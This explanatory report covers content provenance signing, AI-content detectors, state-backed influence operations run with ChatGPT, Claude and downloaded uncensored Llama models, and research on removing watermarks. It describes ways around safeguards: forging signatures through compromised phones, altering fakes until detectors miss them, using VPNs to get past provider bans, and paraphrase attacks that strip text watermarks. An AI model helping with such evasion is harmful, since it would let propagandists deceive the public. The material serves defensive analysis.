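1. The camera holds a private key, which is a secret number, and a certificate that contains the matching public key and identifies the holder.
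2. When the user takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the file.
3. The camera puts the hash into a record, together with information about the camera and a thumbnail of the picture.
4. The camera signs the record with its private key and embeds it in the image file.
5. If the photographer edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second record with the edits and a new hash, and signs it with a key of its own. The first record stays in the file.
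6. The viewer's software checks the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers, and computes the hash again to see whether it matches.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows why the viewer doesn't need the private key. Suppose the hash is 4, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The camera raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The viewer's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody retouches the picture and its hash changes to 9, the check fails. Anyone can work out the private key here by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

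The record can have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. If they then open it in a program that does, the new signature covers the cropped version, and C2PA treats the new signer as vouching for the crop. Montages have a similar weakness. The editing software checks each source picture's record when someone adds the picture, but the finished file usually doesn't contain the source pictures, so a viewer has to rely on that check.

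### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with access to a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed part since. C2PA separately uses a list of trusted certificate issuers to determine whether to trust the signer. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that issues certificates can join the list if it meets the coalition's security requirements.

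C2PA acknowledges that provenance information, such as a camera's signature, "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". A camera will sign photographs of staged and real explosions alike, and someone can post a genuine, signed photograph under a false caption.

Some critics consider even the technical guarantee too weak. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the C2PA standard promises only that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. The hash leaves out a stretch called the exclusion range, so changes there go unnoticed. The critics want a check that covers the whole file, including metadata in other formats. They also say that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology does, which could lead policymakers and the public to trust it too much.

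### Why its supporters prefer signing

The US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts recommended Content Credentials in January 2025. In the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), they reason that if someone consistently signs their media, it is harder to pass off a fake of them as real. For example, if a defence ministry signed every video it released, a journalist who knew this would have good reason to doubt a fake of the minister made with an unmarked model, because it would lack the ministry's signature. The agencies do not expect signing to be enough and want it combined with education, legislation and detection, although they describe detection as a "cat and mouse game".

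Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, again made the case for signing genuine recordings in January 2026. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect that states and organised criminals will be able to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. They call "certifying reality itself" a priority as AI-generated content multiplies, and regard a signature on the original file as the only trustworthy protection against claims that a genuine recording is fake.

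That second use is older than generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS began building tools for verifiable photographs and video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as false.

Young and colleagues also listed 60 combinations of outcomes from checking a file's signed record, watermark and fingerprint, and found that only 20 justified high confidence in the result. All 20 require a valid signed record whose hash matches the file. The record can be in the file itself, or the software can use a watermark to find a stored copy. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because uncertain ones may mislead people.

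The approach also helps when someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that a detector reports it as AI-generated. A tool that reads only the watermark would give that misleading result. One that reads the full record can show the original thumbnail and the area the AI changed, so the viewer can see that the edit was trivial.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that a clip is synthetic when more genuine recordings are signed. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine clips and 100 unsigned synthetic ones from an adversary with its own model. If 50 of the genuine clips have signatures, 9.5% of the unsigned clips are synthetic, compared with 9.1% of all the clips, so the editors learn almost nothing from a missing signature. If 900 have signatures, half of the 200 unsigned clips are synthetic, and it makes sense to check all of them closely. But an editor who rejected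 every unsigned clip would also discard 100 genuine ones.

### Adoption in cameras, newsrooms and platforms

Far too few devices still sign their recordings for a missing signature to be informative. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera with Content Credentials was Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023. Young and colleagues list several later models, including Nikon's Z6 III, Canon's EOS R1 and Google's Pixel 10 phone. Except for the Pixel, these are mostly expensive devices for professionals and enthusiasts.

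Apple joined in September 2026 with its own system, which is available only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max and requires users to choose a special mode (MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*, 2026). On 2 December, Sony launched a service that lets photographers share the result of an authenticity check as a web page (Pageau, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*, 2026). According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the service handles still images but not video. That is a serious gap for war reporting, since the fakes of the burning warship and the Kerch bridge were both videos. C2PA's standard covers video, and a December 2025 version added live streaming.

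In January 2025 the NSA counted more than 200 members of C2PA and over 4,000 of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an affiliated group led by Adobe. These figures don't show how many photographs carry a signature, because a company can be a member without signing anything. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to find nothing to verify until the standard spreads.

News organisations were involved in C2PA from the start. The BBC and Microsoft led Project Origin, one of the two initiatives that merged into C2PA in 2021. The war in Ukraine has given broadcasters a more urgent reason to sign their footage. The Japanese journalist Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), describes the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster and argues that C2PA's role is reversing, from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real. Japanese broadcasters,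 however, can't carry the credentials in the broadcast signal.

Signing is weakest on social media, where most uploads strip the record and a signed photograph can look just like an unsigned one. The Washington Post calls the standard "effectively useless" if platforms don't implement it. C2PA's remedy is to add a watermark, or store a fingerprint, that leads back to a copy of the record in an online database, but the platform or the viewer still has to look it up.

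California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data in standard formats, let users inspect it and keep it where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders produced for sale in the state must offer users the option of adding it. Young and colleagues warn that the Act's wording could also lead platforms to display older kinds of metadata, which anyone can edit because they are unsigned.

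### Compromised devices and photographed screens

An adversary with its own generator could try to get a genuine signature on a synthetic picture, and Young and colleagues explain that this may not require stealing a private key. Secure hardware can stop a key from leaving a device, but it offers much less protection against a malicious program on the same device that sends the hardware something to sign. They consider ordinary computers especially hard to secure because the owner can change any software on them. Phones, in their view, are more manageable.

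Phones are also vulnerable. In August 2026, the security researcher Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a public verification site accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). The app held the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme had defined. Buchanan writes that anyone could do the same at the time with free software that broke into fully updated Pixel phones. Google can eventually patch flaws of that kind, but it can't patch most of the cheap attacks on the hardware itself. Governments and other well-funded groups can also stockpile secret software flaws, and Buchanan considers them the very groups that should not be able to forge signatures.

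C2PA can withdraw trust from a certificate after someone discovers that it has been misused. But an intelligence service could save a forged signature for a crisis in which a false picture needs to be believed for only a few hours.

Apple's design is harder to attack because the sensor signs the picture before ordinary software can touch it. Gregory, who was briefed by Apple, describes how it works. Each sensor generates its own key on the production line and never releases the private half. In Reference mode, it signs the raw data and the earliest time the picture could have been taken. The phone's security chip then signs settings such as zoom and exposure, and the phone soon obtains a latest possible time. If the user wants a shareable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result. Apple also analyses whether the raw data looks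 like the output of its sensors, and can revoke every picture from a suspicious sensor.

The two time limits could help in a case like the warship video. The US Navy could publish a signed picture that shows the carrier undamaged and has an earliest possible time after the alleged fire. Viewers would still need other evidence that the ship in the picture is the same one.

Protecting the signing key doesn't stop someone from photographing a screen. The sensor then signs an accurate record of the light that reached it, but the light came from a synthetic picture. Sony says its cameras can check whether the subject was three-dimensional. According to Gregory, Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its analysis looks for photographed screens. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same problem. Depth checks make the trick harder,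 but they can't rule out a staged scene with real people and props.

### Privacy and witnesses without signing devices

Signing a recording can endanger someone who needs to share it anonymously. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA. The filmmaker entered a name, email address and country when installing it, and later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. The credentials could reveal the filmmaker's identity, even if the footage involved no AI. The World Privacy Forum similarly stresses that C2PA does more than label content, because it gives any system that supports it detailed machine-readable data about the content and its creators.

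C2PA answers privacy concerns by noting that its core standard doesn't record people's identities, which only optional extensions can add. The standard also lets editors remove sensitive information from a record. Apple goes further by putting the same company signature on every finished Reference Image, so the picture doesn't identify the phone. Some developers objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud service.

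Many witnesses will have no signing device. Someone who films an air strike on an old phone can't add a trustworthy signature afterwards. Apple's phone can sign offline, but turning the signed data into a shareable Reference Image requires Apple's servers, which may be unreachable during an internet shutdown. C2PA and the NSA caution against distrusting a recording just because it lacks credentials, though the NSA expects that the public may do so once signing becomes common.

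Signing therefore protects institutions better than individuals. A ministry or broadcaster can keep its keys on a well-defended server and tell people to expect its signature. People can't expect a signature from a bystander, so if an adversary posts a synthetic battle video under a bystander's name, the missing signature is only weak evidence that the video is fake, and an analyst has to examine the video itself.

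### Forensic detection and unfamiliar generators

Developers usually build a forensic detector by training a model on genuine files and on synthetic files from generators they know. The model learns small statistical differences between the two groups and then scores new files. When Hive Moderation rated the warship video 100% likely to be AI-generated, that figure was the software's confidence about one clip, not a measure of how often Hive is wrong.

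Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95% of the time if the generator is known and nobody has altered the file to fool them, but they call this speculation. Detectors that anyone can buy or download do worse. Young and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Shilin Yan and colleagues in which such detectors had a precision below 70% on images from leading generators, meaning that more than three in ten of the images they flagged as synthetic were real.

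As in the fact-checkers' sorted pile, precision falls when fewer of the files are synthetic. Suppose that half of the test images were synthetic and the detector caught 80% of them, both invented figures. A precision of 70% would then mean it wrongly flagged about 34% of the genuine images. On a platform where one image in 100 is synthetic, the same detector would flag 80 synthetic images and about 3,400 genuine ones out of every 10,000, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A platform could not use that detector to label posts automatically, but an analyst who already has other reasons to suspect a file could still make some use of the result.

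An adversary who runs or trains their own model can break both of Microsoft's conditions. How unfamiliar the generator is to detector developers depends on how the adversary obtained it. If the adversary downloads a popular model and uses it unchanged, developers can download the same weights and produce as many training examples as they like. Fine-tuning may change the traces the model leaves in its output. If the adversary trains a model from scratch and keeps it private, developers have no examples until the adversary publishes fakes and somebody identifies them by other means.

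The adversary can also alter its files until a detector no longer flags them. Young and colleagues report research in which such attacks often cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%, with the detector set to produce few false alarms. Microsoft reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2% by training its detector on the altered images, but expects this to stop only less sophisticated attackers. It also advises developers to give only trusted partners access to detectors, limit requests and hide the scores, because an attacker can use the scores to improve a fake. This advice conflicts with the needs of local reporters and volunteer fact-checkers, who rely on public detectors.

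People trust an accurate detector more, so a fake it misses can do more damage than one missed by a less trusted tool. Detectors can also help discredit genuine recordings. Someone can feed a real photograph to an AI generator, obtain a near-copy, and publish the detector's correct verdict on the copy as evidence against the original. A signature on the original would defeat this trick, but a witness without a signing device could not provide one.

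The EU's Code of Practice reflects these doubts. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, and signatories that offer it anyway may restrict the results to verified experts. The measure is optional and covers only content that came from the signatory's own system or underlying model and has lost its marks. It could still help against some adversaries who run their own models. If a developer that publishes its weights also offered a detector trained on that model, the detector might recognise output from downloaded copies, unless they had been heavily modified. A model that a state trained in secret would have no signatory to supply a detector.

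## What state-backed operators use to make synthetic content

Marking laws, chip controls and forensic detectors each work better against some of an adversary's five routes than others, so their value depends on which routes hostile operators take. In most cases that investigators have documented since 2025, the operators used a hosted model, usually ChatGPT or Claude, for at least part of their work. CopyCop, a Russian network, is the clearest case of an operation that runs a downloaded model. None of the cases below involves a state that trained a propaganda model from scratch. But investigators discover hosted use much more easily than self-hosting, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common each route is.

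### CopyCop's downloaded models

Recorded Future, an American company that tracks cyber threats, counted more than 300 websites that the CopyCop network, also called Storm-1516, set up in the first nine months of 2025 (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). It found that at least 141 posed as French news outlets, 35 targeted Americans and 94 targeted Germany's federal election. Other sites posed as a fact-checking organisation and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had never used before. The company thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

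The sites mostly publish real news stories that a language model has rewritten. This makes them look like working newspapers and lends credibility to the false stories that the operators occasionally plant on them, which pro-Russian influencers then spread. When Recorded Future wrote its report, only six of the 35 American sites had carried a planted story or been mentioned on social media.

Several independent pieces of evidence indicate that the network runs its own model:

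- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.
- In March 2025 a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models, appeared on a web domain linked to Dougan.
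- In June 2025 Dougan told a French television crew that he did not rely on commercial AI services. The footage shows a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models.
- The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU had helped pay for the servers.

The evidence for the specific model is weaker. In February 2025, one of the sites published an article containing a stray message from the model that gave its training cutoff as January 2023. Because models often get their own cutoff slightly wrong, Recorded Future took the closest match to be Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has a cutoff of March 2023. It then picked the two most popular uncensored versions, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, as the likely candidates. That is a reasonable guess, but a less popular version would fit the evidence equally well.

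If the guess is right, CopyCop used versions of Llama that other people had already fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests and put online for anyone to download, rather than fine-tuning a model itself. Dougan planned for the network to do its own fine-tuning on TASS articles, but it is not known whether TASS supplied them.

Self-hosting somewhat lowered the quality of the network's output. Recorded Future says that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. The operators had trouble getting articles back in JSON, a structured format that website software can read, and the model's confused replies ended up on the sites. One "exclusive" about Russian plans to strike Ukrainian cities ended with the stray model output "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". These mistakes helped researchers expose the operation, but Recorded Future still rates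 CopyCop's impact as significant compared with other Russian networks, because its planted stories often spread widely and had sometimes entered mainstream political debate.

A watermark detector would probably find nothing on the 300 sites, since there is no sign that Meta trained a watermark into Llama 3. A marking mandate would not have changed Dougan's choice. He said he wanted a different model because of the Western bias he saw in existing ones, and he was running his own before the marking duties in the EU, California or China took effect.

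### What operators do with ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts that they connect to influence operations and publish reports on some of the operations. Both rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 3 means that the content spread among several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means that it reached mainstream media. Whether a watermark could help against these operators depends largely on what they asked the models to write.

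Many state-backed operators wanted short social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. ChatGPT wrote seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. An operator's existing audience therefore seems to matter more than who or what wrote the post.

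OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to influence American debates about technology. One posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, but it had virtually no reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts*. A text watermark would have been little use against either group's comments, because the EU's Code of Practice calls for one only above 200 tokens. Marking is better suited to their pictures, including a cartoon of President Trump that OpenAI found on X. OpenAI's images already came with signed metadata, so the cartoon probably carried a mark when it left ChatGPT.

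Other operators wanted long articles, which are much easier to watermark. A Russian operation that OpenAI named "No Bell" used ChatGPT to write commentary on African politics and placed it on African news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not appear to exist. An Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used the same method in 2026. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors.

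Russian state media worked more openly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service, and an employee of a state-owned outlet who used Claude to prepare captions and voiceover scripts for live television. At least one of these texts went on air. The outlets already had audiences, so the operators did not need fake accounts to find readers. Supposedly independent channels then carried some of the stories, which made them look confirmed.

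Most of these articles probably carried no watermark, even though they came from hosted models. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was concentrating its watermarking on images and audio, and Anthropic began marking Claude's text only that month, at the end of the period its report covers. If the text had been marked, an editor who received a pitch from an unknown journalist could have had it checked for a watermark. A positive result would still have been ambiguous, since many honest writers use AI to polish their English, but it would have been a reason to call the author.

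The operators made crude attempts to hide their use of AI. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. One article appeared on a Ghanaian site with the dashes removed, which garbled the text. Deleting punctuation would barely affect a watermark based on word choice. These operators were hiding their use of AI from human readers, and nothing suggests they had thought about a detector.

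In the most successful operation, "Dark Clark", ChatGPT wrote little of the published content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes how the Russian operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. The operators mainly asked ChatGPT to write reports to their superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk reports that much of the think tank's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

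ChatGPT wrote some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. A person or a voice generator can read a script aloud, so a watermark in the text is of little use to someone who hears the recording. Whether the audio has its own watermark would depend on the tool that produced it.

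Planning also took up much of the work in two of Anthropic's cases. Staff at three Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals. A user whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to manage about 300 fake influencer accounts and draft testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Internal papers like these never reach the public, so marking them would not alert anybody. The provider discovers this use by monitoring its own accounts, which marking laws do not require.

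OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Russian and Iranian operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Iranians also registered Claude accounts with foreign phone numbers. The operators could have downloaded a capable open-weight model without any of this, but for them, at least, a hosted model was worth the inconvenience and the risk of exposure.

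### Operators who use several models

OpenAI and Anthropic can describe only what happened on their own systems, but several of their cases suggest that operators also used other companies' tools. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini's image generator and to modify an image that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that tried to make YouTube videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic banned a Bangladeshi propagandist who had used Claude to write 1,500 image prompts. Claude cannot generate images, so the propagandist probably entered the prompts into another company's model.

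Banned users may also move from one hosted service to another. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation on Claude after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Neither the Kenyan nor the Bangladeshi case appears to involve a government. Both suggest that some operators respond to a ban or a missing feature by switching to another provider, where a marking mandate can still cover their output.

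In a Chinese case, by contrast, the operator went ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI's February report, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

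OpenAI found cartoons and posts that matched the report but did not appear to come from its models. The user's papers described a national effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and mentioned AI models run on the operators' own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The claim is plausible because the models are free and their weights are easy to obtain, but it is only that teams experimented with them, and an official writing for superiors may exaggerate.

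The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. Its most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views. One Pixiv account behind the campaign labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, as is the site's custom, even though its operator was running a covert operation for a state.

In another case, a group that probably worked from mainland China posed as a Hong Kong consultancy and drafted emails offering American officials and policy analysts paid work, much as a foreign intelligence service might. One of its users asked ChatGPT for simple instructions to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program that runs locally, and uploaded a screenshot of the computer's specifications. The user particularly wanted the live face-swap function, which could disguise someone on a video call. OpenAI would not have learned about the program from a more experienced user,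 who would have installed it without asking for help.

### Synthetic video and cloned faces

Investigators have found it harder to identify the generators behind video. The Sora logo revealed the source of some fake videos about the war in Ukraine, but few generators leave such an obvious sign. Recorded Future attributes several videos of invented witnesses to CopyCop, including two from 2025 that smeared Armenia's prime minister and security service. The evidence that CopyCop's articles come from Llama does not show how these videos were made, since Llama 3 8B produces only text.

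The operation behind the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli research centre, combined text and video. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced in August that the company had banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence office for foreign influence, describes AI-generated personas, profile photos and short videos in which a person speaks to the camera. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. Few of the posts got many views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

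A larger video network appeared in autumn 2026, and nobody has established who runs it. In *Stolen Faces*, Bridgman, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced 293 accounts on TikTok and Instagram that had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August, most of them about Canada and its trade war with the United States. By 4 November the videos had 22.1 million plays. The operators take footage of real influencers, replace the voice with a synthetic one and redraw the lips to match. The accounts' activity drops during the night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts have Chinese-language settings, but neither fact links them to a government.

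Bridgman and colleagues showed, without a mark or a forensic detector, that an Instagram video had been manipulated. The October video, about Canadian job losses and tariffs, used the first 21 seconds of a video about dating that an American influencer had posted in June. The researchers compared the two frame by frame and found a correlation of 0.90 for the hair and 0.84 for the eyes, where 1 means identical, but only 0.61 for the mouth. This method requires the original footage, so it cannot expose a person or scene that an AI invented.

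None of the network's videos disclosed the use of AI, and TikTok's own AI label appeared on only 4% of those built from real creators' footage. The low figure has at least two possible explanations. The operators may have used software that adds no mark, or a hosted service whose mark TikTok failed to read, as it failed to read the marks on OpenAI's files in the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Lip-syncing and voice-cloning tools exist both as online services and as downloads, so the use of these techniques does not show which kind of tool the operators had.

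### The cases compared

The table's column on marks is inferred from what each provider marked at the time, not from tests of the published files.

| Case | Actor | Tool | Route | Mark | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, 2025 | Russian network with reported GRU funding | Probably Llama 3 8B for articles | Open-weight model | None likely | Over 300 sites; some stories entered mainstream debate |
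| Campaign against Takaichi, 2025 | Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT for reports; DeepSeek and Qwen claimed | Hosted, and perhaps open-weight | Unknown | Almost none |
| "No Bell", February 2026 | Russian operator | ChatGPT; apparently Gemini for images | Hosted | Unlikely on text, likely on images | Low Category 4 |
| Rybar accounts, February 2026 | Russian network | ChatGPT, and Sora for promotional videos | Hosted | Unlikely on text, likely on video | High Category 3 |
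| Two June 2026 clusters | Probably Chinese | ChatGPT for text and images | Hosted | Unlikely on text, likely on images | Virtually none |
| Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russian operators | ChatGPT for posts | Hosted | Unlikely on text | Low Category 3 |
| Russian state media, September 2026 | Staff and contractors | Claude | Hosted | Unlikely on most text | Published and broadcast |
| Iranian propaganda bodies, September 2026 | Iranian state institutions | Claude | Hosted | Unlikely on most text | Category 3 |
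| Muslim Brotherhood campaign, September 2026 | User linked to UAE officials | Claude | Hosted | Unlikely on most text | Category 3 |
| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | Russian operators | ChatGPT, mainly for internal reports | Hosted | Unlikely on text | Category 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | Iranian operators | ChatGPT | Hosted | Unlikely on text | Nearly 100 articles |
| "Stolen Faces", November 2026 | Unknown | Lip-syncing and voice software | Unknown | Unknown | 22.1 million plays |

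### Why the known cases mislead

Nine of the twelve operations in the table used only hosted models, as far as anyone knows. That share may not be representative of hostile operators, because most of the table comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can read what their users type but cannot see models running on other people's servers. A self-hosted operation is discovered only when its operators make a mistake or talk about it, and CopyCop's operators did both.

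The effect on the count can be large. Suppose that 100 operations exist and that half of them run their own models. If the laboratories catch 40% of the hosted ones and outsiders expose 4% of the others, the public learns of 20 hosted operations and 2 self-hosted ones. Hosted models then appear to account for 91% of cases, although the true figure is 50%. In general,

true ratio of hosted to self-hosted = observed ratio × (share of self-hosted operations exposed ÷ share of hosted operations exposed).

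If published cases include ten hosted operations for every self-hosted one, but outsiders expose self-hosted operations at a tenth of the rate of hosted ones, the true ratio is 1 to 1. If they expose them at a fiftieth of the rate, there are five self-hosted operations for every hosted one. Nobody knows either exposure rate, so the published cases are compatible with almost any split.

The laboratories also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic cautions that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. A routine operation that uses Claude to translate press releases may never appear in a report. The labels are also rough, because a laboratory may see an operator write status reports without seeing the tool that makes the propaganda. Without the polished progress report, OpenAI might have recorded that its refusal had stopped the campaign against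 Takaichi.

The self-hosted operations that are discovered are probably the careless ones. CopyCop's stray messages came from a small model whose makers had weakened it by removing its refusals. An operator with a newer open-weight model and someone to read the articles before publication would leave fewer clues. CopyCop shows that a network can run its own model at scale, but it may understate the quality that others achieve.

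### Evidence that could show the true shares

A better estimate would start from published content instead of one company's users. Social networks often find covert operations through signs such as shared phone numbers or synchronised posting, which have little to do with which generator the operators used. Researchers could draw a random sample of images and videos from these operations, pick out the synthetic ones, and run every provider's detector on them.

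The result would need correcting for lost marks. If detectors found marks on 300 of 1,000 synthetic images in the sample, and tests with known files showed that 60% of marks survive on that platform, about 500 of the images would have come from services that mark their output. The other 500 would have come from the operators' own models, from services that ignore the law, or from people who deliberately stripped the mark, so own-model adversaries would have made at most half of the sample. Forensic detectors trained on popular open-weight generators could then narrow the range. The estimate would cover only operations that platforms catch, and it would not work for comments too short to hold a watermark.

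Providers could fill part of that gap for text. OpenAI already matches posts on X and Telegram with text that its models produced, and it concluded from a similar comparison that the campaign against Takaichi had not used its models. If the other large providers searched their records for the same sample of posts, the number that none of them recognised would be an upper limit on the number from self-hosted models, because the unmatched posts would also include some hosted text that the operators had rewritten. Providers would have to keep users' output long enough to do this, which would reduce users' privacy. Brandt's proposal that AI companies publish regular threat reports, as social networks do, would help only if the companies also counted in the same way.

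Evidence from inside an operation would settle individual cases. A seized server would show which models the operators had installed. Payment records can show who bought the hardware, as American officials' account of the GRU's role in CopyCop suggests. Such evidence is rare and comes from the operations that governments care most about.

Repeating the sample over time would test the sceptics' prediction that marking mandates push capable operators towards their own models. The EU's transition period for older generators is over, so marks should now become more common in ordinary synthetic content. If marks meanwhile became rarer in state-backed networks, and tests showed that platforms still preserved them as well as before, some operators would probably have switched to their own models.

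## Whether a mark survives an adversary who holds the model

If marks become rarer in the output of state-backed networks, the operators may have stripped them from a hosted model's output, erased them from a model they downloaded, or used a model that never added them. What investigators can conclude from a missing mark depends on how well marks survive in each case.

### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

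*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the content noticeably worse. The proof does not rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive a fixed list of changes, such as cropping a picture or swapping a few words.

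The proof supposes that the attacker will accept any text as good as the original. A student who hands in a generated essay, for example, needs only an essay that would get the same grade, not necessarily a reworded version of the original. The proof also assumes that the attacker can judge whether a new version is as good as the original, that small random changes often preserve quality, and that a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to any other.

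An attacker who keeps only the changes that preserve quality will drift away from the starting text until the result is close to a random pick from all the good answers. A usable detector has to leave almost all good answers unflagged, because people write good answers too, so the final text will almost certainly test as unmarked. With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that it still tests as marked falls towards 1%. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

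The second assumption fails when a question has only one good answer, but then the model also has no room to hide a watermark. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plain-language account of the proof, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) expect the balance to shift further towards attackers, because better models judge quality better but don't make watermarks easier to hide. An attacker can even ask the watermarked model to judge quality, since a yes-or-no answer is too short to hold a watermark.

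Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks in a small open model. The average z-score of the attacked texts fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to below 1.65, a level that about 5% of unmarked texts exceed. When asked to compare the versions, GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly. That comparison covers only successful attacks, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the attack did not work perfectly or very efficiently.

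### How often removal works in practice

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the two assumptions hold. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to generate 270 texts with three different watermarks, and ran seven versions of the attack, from swapping single words to rewriting whole documents.

In a test of how far the texts drifted, a language model had to pick which of two possible originals an edited text came from. If the drift were as thorough as the proof requires, the model could only guess. After up to 1,000 edits, the models used still identified the right original in all 4,555 tests. The quality judges were also unreliable. The best, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, misjudged about one edit in five.

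The attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. Ten volunteers compared a sample of these successes with the originals and judged about 60% of them worse. The success rate was 10.5% when counting only removals that preserved quality.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect every good answer to every other. For example, changing one well-known film plot into another a sentence at a time would produce muddled mixtures of the two along the way, which a strict judge would reject.

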